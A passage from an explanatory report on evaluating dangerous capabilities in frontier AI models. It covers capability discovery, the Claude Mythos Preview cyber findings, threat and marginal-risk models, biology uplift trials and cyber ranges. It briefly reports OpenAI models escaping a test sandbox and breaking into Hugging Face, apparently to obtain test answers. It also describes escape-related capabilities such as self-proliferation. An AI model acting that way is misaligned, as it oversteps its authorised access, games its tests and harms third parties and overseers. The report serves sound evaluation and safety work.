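The search also stopped well before it ran out of new tasks. About 27% of proposals were new over the whole run, and about 20% were still new at the end. With Claude Sonnet 3.5 as the scientist, the program found 2,873 new tasks for GPT-4o, more than twice as many as with GPT-4o as the scientist. They included odder tasks, such as designing a language for a species that navigates by echo. Repeated runs with GPT-4o as the scientist produced similar collections of tasks. Lu and colleagues recommend using several different models as scientists.

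*Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) uses a similar scientist, with a prompt that asks for tasks that could reveal "surprising capabilities or failures". The prompt also invites the scientist to predict whether the subject will succeed, which is useful because an evaluator can then check which results were surprising.

Lu and colleagues tested only single written exchanges, in which the subject had no tools, so their setup could not have found an ability that takes hours of work on a computer. A scientist model must also be able to describe a task and what a good answer would look like, which gets harder as the subject becomes more capable than the scientist.

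### Testing during training

Developers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints or snapshots, and can test them before the model is finished. Anthropic tested several snapshots of Mythos Preview and considered the trend across them as well as the results for the final candidates. For its automatic tests of biological and chemical risk, it reported the highest score from any snapshot as an estimate of the most the model could do.

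The main benefit of looking for capabilities during training is early warning. Signs during training suggested that Mythos Preview would have very strong general capabilities, and Anthropic was concerned enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour internal review before letting staff use a model widely.

But developers usually test snapshots with existing tests, which can show when a known ability appears but miss any ability that nobody has a test for. Human trials are also too slow to repeat on every snapshot. Anthropic ran its biology red teaming and uplift trials on an earlier snapshot of Mythos Preview, then used automated tests to argue that this snapshot was comparable to the final model. This approach could have missed an ability that appeared later in training and that the automated tests didn't cover.

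### Reports from users

Users find abilities that evaluators miss, partly because users far outnumber evaluators. If an ability shows up in one of every 100,000 prompts, a hundred testers writing 200 prompts each would have about an 18% chance of seeing it. Users who send ten million prompts between them would see it about a hundred times.

Ganguli and colleagues give the example of AI Dungeon, a game built on a version of GPT-3 given further training in fantasy role-play. Players discovered that, with the right inputs, it would discuss any topic. A product that seemed to have one purpose gave them access to the full range of GPT-3's abilities.

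Users can report an ability only after they have the model, which is late if the ability is dangerous. Someone who finds a harmful use may also choose not to report it. Users can also be wrong about what they have seen. In the first weeks of internal use, some Anthropic staff claimed that Mythos Preview had independently made a major research contribution. When the company followed up, it found that each contribution was real but smaller than, or different from, what they had first thought. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

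### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws is the best-known recent example of an unplanned ability. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the model for it. They attribute the skill to general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which they say also made the model better at repairing flaws.

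This explanation is plausible, since a programmer also needs to understand a flaw to fix it. But the word "explicitly" limits the claim to saying that nobody aimed for the skill, which outsiders can't check. The model could still have learned a great deal about hacking from its training text. That text evidently contained material on the subject, because the model occasionally referred to published walkthroughs when Anthropic's researchers asked it to exploit some known flaws.

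Anthropic found Mythos Preview's ability to develop working attacks on its own because it was already testing its models for that ability. The company regularly ran its models against about a thousand open-source projects and graded the severity of the crashes they caused. Claude Opus 4.6, the previous leading model, almost never developed a working attack on its own. In one experiment with Firefox, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment.

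Staff got access to an early version on 24 February 2026, and tests over the following weeks showed how large the change was. Mythos Preview saturated most of Anthropic's existing security tests, so a small team had it search real software for undiscovered flaws. This task was open-ended, and the model couldn't have memorised the answers because nobody had found them yet. Cheng and colleagues say the model's ability to build complete attacks from the flaws it found worried Anthropic most in this internal testing.

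Carlini and colleagues report that the model found thousands of serious software flaws. Professional reviewers checked 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. At the time of the announcement, software makers had fixed fewer than 1% of the potential flaws, and Anthropic kept the details of the rest secret, so outsiders could not verify most of the total. Some Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working attack by morning.

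It is less clear whether Anthropic could have foreseen such a large jump. After seeing the results, Carlini and colleagues wrote that "the trajectory is clear", because a few months earlier models could exploit only fairly simple flaws, and not long before that they could hardly find any. But a month before the results, Anthropic had described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. A score near zero is also a poor basis for forecasting the next one. AISI later reported that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends.

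Surprise was a fair excuse the first time better general coding ability also made a model better at hacking. After April 2026, any developer that trained a much better general coding model had good reason to expect this side effect, whether or not it wanted it.

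## What makes a capability dangerous

An evaluator who discovers an ability still has to decide whether it is dangerous. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could cause extreme harm, from alignment evaluations, which test whether it has a propensity to do so. It gives tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage as examples of extreme harm.

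Misuse and misalignment are separate risks, and a model can do badly on one and well on the other. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, points out that a perfectly obedient model may help a malicious user do harm. Shevlane and colleagues therefore advise developers to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm if it were misused or misaligned. A developer could still release such a model, but only with very strong controls against misuse and very strong evidence that it behaves as intended.

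Shevlane and colleagues list nine dangerous capabilities. Five would help someone attack or influence other people: cyberattack, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, and acquiring weapons. Two would mainly help a model escape human control: situational awareness (knowing, for instance, whether it is in a test or in real use) and self-proliferation (getting out of its environment and running copies of itself elsewhere). The remaining two, long-term planning and building AI systems, could serve either purpose.

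Company safety frameworks cover fewer abilities. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) reports that each member's framework includes at least two of three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; and advanced autonomous behaviour. Google DeepMind (2025) later added harmful manipulation to its framework.

Evaluators can use the list of nine capabilities to decide what to test for, but not to judge whether a capability they find is dangerous. One of its examples of political strategy is doing well in forecasting competitions about world affairs, which is harmless in itself. The list also leaves out reading and web browsing because they are useful for many things, although an attacker may need both.

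### Actor, harm and environment

CSIS also defines a dangerous capability as one that weakens an obstacle to causing harm. Whether a capability is dangerous therefore depends on the actor, the harm and the environment.

Who uses a model matters because people start with different resources. A model that explains uranium enrichment might help a state that already has nuclear engineers and civilian reactors, but an ordinary person would still lack centrifuges. Researchers reported in 2026 that they had used AI models to design viruses that infect bacteria, and that 16 of the nearly 300 designs they made and tested worked. CSIS notes that this took experts, specially trained models and extensive laboratory work, so the ability could help a well-equipped laboratory but does little for a novice.

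How dangerous a capability is also depends on the harm in question and on the environment. A model that writes convincing propaganda makes it easy to produce large amounts of it, but swaying an election also requires an audience that trusts the source. A model that finds software flaws is a greater threat to a company that takes months to install updates than to one that installs them overnight.

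### A threat model step by step

A threat model puts these elements in order. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that analysts work both backward from a catastrophe to what AI might contribute and forward from what models can do to possible harms.

An ordinary crime illustrates the method. Suppose a small gang wants to lock a hospital's computer files and demand a ransom. It has money, computers and experience of fraud, but nobody who is good at breaking into networks. The attack has four steps. The percentages below are invented, and each assumes the earlier steps have worked.

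| Step | Gang alone | Gang with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Break into the network | 5% | 50% |
| Reach the important machines unnoticed | 40% | 40% |
| Lock the files | 90% | 99% |
| Collect the ransom without getting caught | 50% | 50% |
| All four steps | 0.9% | 9.9% |

Nearly all of the added danger comes from the model's help with the first step, which is the bottleneck. If the model helped only with locking files, the gang's overall chance of success would rise from 0.9% to 0.99%. An evaluator who tested only file locking would see a near-perfect score but learn very little about the danger.

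The gang still has to negotiate with the hospital and move the money without the model's help. As long as it has only a 50% chance of doing both, its overall chance of success cannot exceed 50%, however good the model becomes at the other steps.

An intelligence service that already gets into 80% of its targets would gain less from the model. Even if the model made every break-in succeed, the service's overall chance would improve by at most a quarter. The result also depends on the hospital. If it keeps copies of its files offline, so that locking them works only 10% of the time, the gang's chance with the model falls from 9.9% to 1%.

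Sometimes the AI system itself is the actor. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to get the solutions to the test. CSIS describes this as a combination of dangerous capability and misalignment. In such cases, evaluators need to know what the model tends to do as well as what it can do.

Threat models cover only the paths to harm that somebody has thought of. Shevlane and colleagues expect this to be a particular problem with highly capable models, which could find strategies that no analyst anticipated.

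### Marginal risk

The model in the example adds nine percentage points to the gang's chance of success, compared with having no model. But suppose the gang could already download an older model that gets it into 40% of networks and is as good at locking files as the new one. The gang's chance would then be 7.9% before the new model came out, and the new model would add only two points.

This addition is the model's marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, apply the idea to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They ask how much risk such a model adds to what people can already do with closed models or older technology, such as a web search. Their method has six steps:

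1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how much risk already exists.
3. Establish which defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that the models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. One study, for example, found that open models could give accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. But such information is also on the internet, so the finding doesn't show that the models increased the risk.

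Developers have adopted similar reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) asks whether people with little scientific training could acquire, make or use a biological weapon much more easily with a model than with the other resources available to them.

### A model no better than one already released

OpenAI faced this case in August 2025, when it released the open-weight model gpt-oss. A developer can't recall a model once people have copied its weights, so *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) gave the difference between the new model and existing ones more weight than earlier OpenAI assessments had. It compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models and with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that did not refuse harmful requests.

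*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of practical biological know-how and troubleshooting. Other leading open-weight models did about as well, so gpt-oss added little beyond them on this measure. But the best models scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts, so any of them might add a great deal compared with a world without language models.

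Releasing a model can increase risk even if an equally capable one is already available. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) consider a developer that weakens its safeguards because a competitor's equally capable model has weaker ones. The risk of misuse stays the same only if attackers already know about the competitor's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues doubt the first two conditions and think the third is unlikely to hold.

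Accidents are a separate problem because they become more common as more people use a risky model. If two models each had an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance of at least one escaping would be almost 2%.

The risk a model adds can also change after release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that a model adds little risk if it only reproduces abilities that are already cheap and widely available. But it warns that users can train an open-weight model further and weaken its protections, so a release-day comparison with existing tools doesn't establish how much harm will follow.

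Judging developers by marginal risk can also leave nobody responsible. Williams and colleagues imagine a man who worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's operator can truthfully say that its own precautions would not have saved him, yet some courts would still hold all of the operators liable. A developer can use marginal risk to estimate what its own restraint would achieve, but a small marginal risk doesn't mean the capability is harmless.

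### An ability that also helps defenders

Many dangerous abilities are dual-use, with both beneficial and harmful uses. For example, finding software flaws helps attackers, but defenders also have to find a flaw before they can repair it. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open-weight models added little risk in this area, partly because defenders could use them too. They assumed that defenders would keep better access than attackers to the best tools and invest in using them, and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved.

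The number of software flaws attackers can use depends partly on how many defenders repair. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each find any given flaw with probability *p*, independently of each other. If defenders repair everything they find before attackers can use it, attackers are left with an average of 100*p*(1 − *p*) usable flaws. If defenders repair only half of what they find, the average rises to 100*p*(1 − *p*/2).

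| Chance of finding each flaw (*p*) | Usable flaws if defenders repair all they find | Usable flaws if defenders repair half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 |

If all repairs are made, better models help attackers at first and defenders later, but if only half are made, attackers keep gaining as models improve. The calculation leaves out a good deal, including that attackers and defenders who use the same model will tend to find the same flaws, which favours whoever starts first. But it shows that equal access to a model doesn't guarantee that attackers and defenders benefit equally. Repairs can lag far behind discoveries, as they did with the flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found.

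Defenders do benefit in practice. CSIS reports that AI systems in a competition run by DARPA, a US defence research agency, found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced 11 repairs. After the break-in, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days. CSIS concludes that governments should avoid restricting such models too heavily and make sure that defenders can use them before attackers do. That advice suits software better than biology, because vaccines take far longer to develop and distribute than software updates.

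### Relative, bottleneck and threat simulation assessments

The Frontier Model Forum describes three ways of testing whether a model brings a threat closer.

In a relative assessment, developers compare a new model with one they have already judged safe. If the new model scores consistently lower on relevant benchmarks, they infer that it is safe too. They can also accept a model of similar ability if they give it the same safeguards. The comparison takes only days, but the inference is sound only if the earlier judgement was right and the benchmarks cover the abilities that matter. The benchmarks may not cover a new skill, such as interpreting images from a laboratory, that helps a novice complete a difficult step.

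A bottleneck assessment tests the ability that experts think an attacker lacks. If the gang in the example can't break into networks and the model can't help with that, the gang is still unlikely to succeed, even if the model is excellent at everything else. Developers often compare a novice using the model with human experts. If the novice does much worse, they treat that as evidence that the obstacle remains.

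That conclusion is wrong if the experts have picked the wrong bottleneck. The gang might buy stolen passwords, for example, and no longer need to break in. Two models can also get past an obstacle together that neither could alone, if one is good at ideas and the other at carrying them out. Passing the test shows only that one obstacle has become weaker. CSIS cites a study in which a model made non-experts much better at writing a laboratory protocol, and a separate trial that found no significant effect on completing the laboratory work.

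In a threat simulation, people or models carry out a large part of an attack, using safe substitutes for anything harmful. When people take part, it is a large uplift trial. Evaluators don't have to guess which step is the bottleneck, because they measure success over many steps at once. If the model makes little difference, they infer that it adds little risk in that scenario.

Simulations can overstate or understate the risk. The organisers give participants a clear goal, materials and perhaps a laboratory, which removes obstacles that a real attacker would face. But a small trial can miss a real effect. If a model doubles the success rate from 4% to 8%, a trial with 50 people in each group would produce, on average, four successes with the model and two without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The Forum adds that these studies are too expensive to run for every model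 and suggests using them periodically to assess the general level of risk.

### A chain of small improvements

Relative assessments can also miss increases in risk that build up over several releases. The Forum says that a modest improvement over an earlier model may not need an in-depth assessment if the new model appears far from a dangerous level. Suppose a novice has a 1% chance of completing some attack without AI, and a developer accepts any model that raises this chance by no more than one percentage point over its predecessor. If every model adds the full point, the chance is 11% after ten releases, even though the developer might have rejected a single model that raised it by ten points.

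In general, if the risk starts at *r* and each release adds *d*, the risk after *n* releases is *r* + *nd*. It passes any fixed limit *L* once *n* is greater than (*L* − *r*)/*d*, and a smaller *d* only delays this. The risk stays below a limit only if the increases shrink quickly enough from one release to the next. For example, if the first release added one percentage point and each later release added half as much as the one before, the novice's chance would never reach 3%.

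Measurement error makes the problem worse. A benchmark with 100 tasks can have a margin of error of about ten points, so a developer could find no clear difference between each model and its predecessor even as the models' real ability kept rising.

The steps can also come from different companies, and the Forum calls the result "risk creep". *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* attributes the danger to baselines that include the riskiest models already available, because each new release raises the baseline for the next. The combined risk may become unacceptable even if every developer's assessment is accurate.

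Comparing every model with the same starting point avoids this, though it can put a developer at a disadvantage if its competitors don't do the same. Some developers decide in advance how large an improvement will trigger a fuller assessment. In the example, a limit of three points above the last fully assessed model would trigger a fuller assessment at the fourth release. But that assessment has to measure the whole increase over the novice's original 1%. If it measures only the increase since the previous full assessment, the same problem continues in larger steps.

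## Tests for help with biological weapons and for cyberattack ability

Evaluators can test a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks much more directly than its ability to help with biological weapons. For cyberattacks, they can build a copy of a company's network, running the software that real companies use, and let a model try to break in without harming anyone. They can't ask volunteers to make a biological weapon to see whether a chatbot helps, so they rely on safe substitutes called proxy tests, such as virology questions, written plans or laboratory work with a harmless virus.

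A model can usually complete a cyber test by itself, so evaluators can repeat the test as soon as a new model comes out. A laboratory trial in biology needs people to do the physical work, so the result depends on them as well as the model, and the trial can take months. By late 2026, evaluators had cybersecurity results for that autumn's models, while the largest laboratory trial in biology had used models from mid-2025.

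### Questions about virology

The cheapest biology tests are sets of questions. The Virology Capabilities Test, developed by the non-profit SecureBio, has 322 difficult questions about why experiments fail and how to fix them. The Hindustan Times article *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that about three dozen leading experts took parts of the test and averaged 22%, while the latest models scored 55% to 61% on their own.

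Small differences between models on this test mean little. When Anthropic updated its version of the test, Claude Mythos 5's score rose from 56% to 59% and Claude Opus 5's fell from 59% to 55%, which reversed their order. The lead over the experts is more than 30 points, too large to explain this way.

A model's score also doesn't show how much it would help a beginner. In February 2026, Zhang and colleagues at the AI company Scale AI published a study of biology novices who took the test with a model's help. The novices scored 28%, which is better than the experts but about half of what the latest models score alone. They used older models, which may explain some of the gap. But a novice who copied a model's answers would get that model's score, so any remaining gap must come from how the novices used the models. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, Zhang and colleagues wrote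 that it was unclear whether models that do well on biology benchmarks help novices do better than they would with the internet alone.

### Writing a plan for an experiment

A protocol is a written plan for an experiment. Writing one is closer to laboratory work than answering questions is, because the writer has to choose the steps and put them in order. The UK's AI Security Institute asked people without expertise to write protocols for recreating a virus, some with a model and some with only the internet. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those with a model.

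Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* describes this as making success "almost five times more likely", but an odds ratio compares odds instead of probabilities. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If 10% of people succeed with the internet alone, their odds are 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. Multiplying those odds by 4.7 gives 0.52, which is a probability of 34%.

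| Success with the internet alone | Success with a model | How many times as likely |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5% | 4.5 |
| 10% | 34% | 3.4 |
| 40% | 76% | 1.9 |

"Almost five times" is therefore accurate only if very few people succeed without a model. But the effect is large in every row, and Transformer also reports that the institute tested the ability in a real laboratory, so the finding doesn't rest only on how convincing the protocols looked.

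Anthropic ran a similar writing trial with a 2026 model, Claude Mythos Preview. *Section 2*, a third party's notes on the model's system card, reports that protocols written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with the older Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a complete protocol. Oddly, people did worse with Opus 4.6 than with its predecessor. Differences between the groups of participants may have moved the average by about one failure, which makes the improvement of 2.3 from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview less certain.

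Even if the improvement is real, it hardly changes how often a protocol would work, because one critical failure is enough to ruin it. If failures are scattered at random among the protocols, with an average of *m* each, the share of protocols with none is e^(−*m*). This share is 0.14% at an average of 6.6 and 1.4% at 4.3. If a later model brought the average down to 1, it would be 37%. Working protocols could therefore appear suddenly even if errors fell steadily, as correct sums do when arithmetic is scored by exact match.

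### The laboratory trial

The best evidence on whether models help beginners in a laboratory comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The developers' filters for dangerous requests were switched off. The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions.

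The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The researchers set a goal for each task but gave no instructions, and participants had to pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The people who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

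Four of the 77 people in the group with models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the group without (6.6%). If two more people with models had finished, their group would have had the higher completion rate.

With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a useful effect. Hong and colleagues chose the number of participants expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish. They later calculated that, at the internet group's actual success rate of 6.6%, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, which would mean about 12% of the model group finishing (nine or ten of the 77 people). It had a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3, which would mean about 17% finishing (13 people).

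The trial is still good evidence against an effect as large as the researchers had planned for. If models had enabled 40% of novices to finish, about 31 people in that group would have finished. Four did, and chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large.

### Progress on parts of the work

The results look better for the models on single tasks, where the group with models had the higher success rate on four of the five. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 53 of 77 people with models succeeded (69%), compared with 42 of 76 without (55%). If models made no difference, a lead at least this large would occur about 6% of the time. People with models also succeeded about six days earlier on average.

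Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. They estimated that access to AI models multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both a moderate handicap and a substantial benefit, but they estimated an 85.5% probability of some benefit. They chose this analysis after the trial, once they had seen how few people finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

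They also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps and counted how many people reached each one. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22, all except the final step of assembling DNA. The steps aren't independent, because anyone who gets to a late step has passed the earlier ones, but the result suggests that the models helped people to get started and get further.

Small benefits on each task could compound, but the trial showed no sign of this. If a model multiplied the chance of success by 1.4 on each of three independent tasks, it would multiply the chance of completing all three by about 2.7 (1.4³). In the same statistical analysis, the estimated benefit for the three core tasks together was 1.3 times, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

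### Why the models did not help more

One explanation is that laboratory skill is mostly tacit knowledge, which people learn by watching and practising. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits this explanation. But experts thought that growing cells would depend on such knowledge more than any other task, and it was much easier than expected. Over half of the people without models managed it.

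The models' advice was also often wrong. When participants had to choose DNA fragments and reagents, those with models made their first requests sooner than the others but got them right no more often. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, told Hindustan Times that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". A later analysis of the participants' conversations with the models, by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, found frequent incorrect advice and concluded that tacit knowledge was not the only obstacle, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*.

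An expert can often spot such mistakes and ask a better question, but a novice may not know enough to. This may explain why models do well on benchmarks, where experts write the questions in technical language, but help beginners much less. Participants who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells than those who used them less, so they did not simply need to ask more questions. Over the weeks, participants with models became less convinced that the models helped, while those without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

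The trial is an imperfect guide to a real attempt to make a weapon. It removed some obstacles by giving participants a fully equipped laboratory, all the necessary materials and hourly pay. But a real attacker could spend more than eight weeks, use a newer model, and practise getting good answers from a model for longer than the trial's four hours of training. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the trial as a worst-case estimate.

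Transformer reports more worrying results from the AI Security Institute, whose internal studies found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they have access to AI models. This alone doesn't show that they succeeded because of the models, since five people in the trial by Hong and colleagues completed the core tasks without AI. No comparable randomised laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published.

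### Experts working with newer models

For the 2026 models, most of the public evidence comes from experts instead of novices, so it bears on a different threat from the one in the laboratory trial. The trial was about a beginner repeating known work, whereas an expert with a model's help resembles a well-equipped group trying to make something new.

Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked specialists in biological and chemical defence to develop attack scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (insights that few experts in the world could offer). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Two of the chemists compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. When ratings differ this much, the choice of experts can decide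 the result. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* suggests that fewer than ten experts may have taken part, although Anthropic's conclusion about new kinds of weapons depended mostly on these exercises.

Anthropic also used a beneficial task of similar difficulty to test whether a model can replace rare expertise. Five biologists with doctorates, two of them experts in plant disease, each worked with a specialist in language models for 16 hours on a plan to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. The experts' teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best non-expert team beat one of the expert teams on every measure.

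This suggests that a good scientist with a model can do much of the planning in a neighbouring field. It's weak evidence about how much of that ability came from the model, because no team worked without one. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model, but people can misjudge what they could have done without it.

The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, describes larger exercises of this kind. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the results in a review in his newsletter, thezvi. One scenario involved bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and the other involved rare earths, with 16 participants in each. Thirteen participants in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 in the rare earths scenario said they could not have completed the task in the available 16 hours without the model. The graders estimated that reproducing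 the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. If 16 hours is two working days, the teams worked about seven times faster than they could have without the model.

The work was fast, but the plans were not very practical. No report in these exercises has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the highest-rated one came from a team of bacteriophage experts. The system card describes the model as highly capable at reviewing literature and analysing data, but poor at judging which ideas are new and which technical details matter. Anthropic found a related weakness in Mythos 5.1, which gave optimistic plans and readily corrected them when a user objected. Users who knew what to object to caught more errors. The same weakness would help explain why the novices in the laboratory trial gained so little.

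### Puzzles and software flaws

Cyber evaluators can score a model on what attackers want to do. The simplest tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to retrieve hidden text. These are easy to mark because the model is very unlikely to guess the text. Each challenge usually tests one or two skills, such as breaking a badly designed cipher or exploiting a faulty website. The model can assume that a solution exists, whereas someone attacking a real company doesn't know whether there is a way in.

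Vulnerability research, the search for flaws in real software, is closer to an attacker's work. Evaluators can test a model on known flaws or have it look for new ones. With known flaws, they know how many there are to find, so they can calculate the share that the model misses. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 on 1,829 flaws that others had already published. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model found 89.6% of them, while Opus 5.5 found 81.3% with its safeguards off.

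Testing a model on published flaws has a drawback, because the model may have read about some of them during training. The share of flaws it finds also doesn't measure how many false alarms it raises. Searching for unknown flaws avoids memorised answers, but nobody knows how many flaws the model has overlooked. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has searched its code with several generations of Claude models. An engineer there told Help Net Security that each round had left fewer and subtler flaws, yet Mythos 5.2 did roughly twice as well as Mythos 5.1 on Mozilla's measures. Anthropic says an unnamed security firm found that one in six of the flaws Mythos found had been missed by every other leading model the firm tried, so at least one of those models had found each of the remaining flaws.

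An attacker who finds a flaw still has to write an exploit, a program that makes use of it. Mythos 5.2 succeeded at 341 of 869 tasks (39%) in ExploitGym, a test of this skill, according to thezvi. Some of the tasks have no solution, so the model's success rate on the solvable ones is higher. It has almost saturated another test, ExploitBench.

### A simulated company network

A cyber range is a simulated network on which people or models can practise attacks. The AI Security Institute uses a range called The Last Ones, which represents a company's internal network. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the model has to steal sensitive data from a protected database and the full attack takes 32 steps. These include exploring the network, stealing passwords and moving from one machine to another. The model works through a simple harness with standard security-testing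 tools, and a run can use up to 100 million tokens. The institute groups the steps into nine milestones and gives credit for each, so a run that fails near the end scores higher than one that fails at the start.

In April 2026, the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 runs. In May it reported 6 of 10. With only ten runs per test, these success rates are rough estimates. The 95% interval runs from about 7% to 65% for April and from about 26% to 88% for May. If nothing had changed between the two tests, a difference of at least three successes would occur by chance about 37% of the time. The results are stronger evidence that a model can complete the attack at all, since one success is enough to show that.

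The better evidence for rapid progress comes from many tasks of different lengths. The UK AI Security Institute estimates a time horizon for cyber tasks, much as METR does for software tasks. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the horizon's doubling time at roughly eight months, or growth of about 2.8 times a year. Models released in 2026 have exceeded that trend.

Progress from one model to the next has been less regular. In June, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was only modestly better than Mythos Preview on its cyber tests, though far ahead of Claude Opus 4.8. By late September, Anthropic had reported that Opus 5.5 matched or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on every cyber evaluation in its system card, so a model from a less powerful line had caught up within weeks.

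### What the ranges leave out

The institute's range has no active defenders. In a well-run company, security staff watch for suspicious activity, disconnect infected machines and change stolen passwords. A model on the range can act conspicuously without being stopped, and a failed attempt uses up only time and tokens.

To see how much this could matter, suppose a model would complete all 32 steps 60% of the time if nobody interfered, and that the defenders have the same chance at each step of noticing the attack and ending it.

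| Chance of being caught at each step | Chance of avoiding detection for 32 steps | Chance that the attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 60% |
| 1% | 72% | 43% |
| 5% | 19% | 12% |
| 10% | 3% | 2% |

Even fairly inattentive defenders would stop most of these attacks, because the attacker has to avoid detection so many times. The table is only an illustration, since some steps are much easier to detect than others. A model that knew someone was watching might also take more care, but nobody can tell whether it would from tests on an undefended range.

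Anthropic stated a similar limit on its own results. *What Is Inside Claude Mythos Preview?* (Huang, 2026) reports that, according to the system card, the model carried out simulated attacks on small networks with a "weak security posture". Many real organisations fit that description, and an attacker who only wants money can choose among them. If a model has a 30% chance of breaking into any one undefended company, and the attempts are independent, it has a 97% chance of breaking into at least one of ten.

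In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part in any test. A single incident can't give a success rate, but it shows that the skills measured on the ranges carry over to at least some real networks. Evaluators have no comparable check on their biology tests.

### From good parts to a whole attack

Success rates multiply over the steps of an attack, as they do over the tokens of an answer. A model with a 90% chance of completing each of 32 independent steps completes the whole attack only 3.4% of the time (0.9³²). To complete it 30% of the time, the model needs a success rate of 96.3% on each step, and for 60% it needs 98.4%. An increase from 96.3% to 98.4% would be hard to detect in a test of single steps, but it doubles the number of successful attacks.

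Retries can raise these figures, but tests of separate skills can also overstate a model's ability. They usually give the model a clean starting point, whereas in a real attack it has to work with the results of earlier steps and keep track of what it has already tried. It also has to choose the next step, which single-step tests don't measure.

In the biology tests, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. In another test, the model had to design DNA that would get past DNA suppliers' screening and work as intended. It got the highest possible marks on two of the five criteria but met all five for only one of ten viruses. Anthropic intends to retire this test because the automatic marking can pass designs that would not work and fail some that might.

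Cyber evaluators can deal with this problem by running the whole attack on a cyber range, and could add defenders to make it more realistic. Biologists cannot do the same, and even the trial by Hong and colleagues divided the work into separate tasks. Participants did not have to carry the product of one task into the next, and the researchers had simplified some tasks, especially assembling DNA. Four people with models and five without completed the core tasks, which showed that they could do each part but not that they could have run the whole project alone.

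## Elicitation and the evidence that a capability is absent

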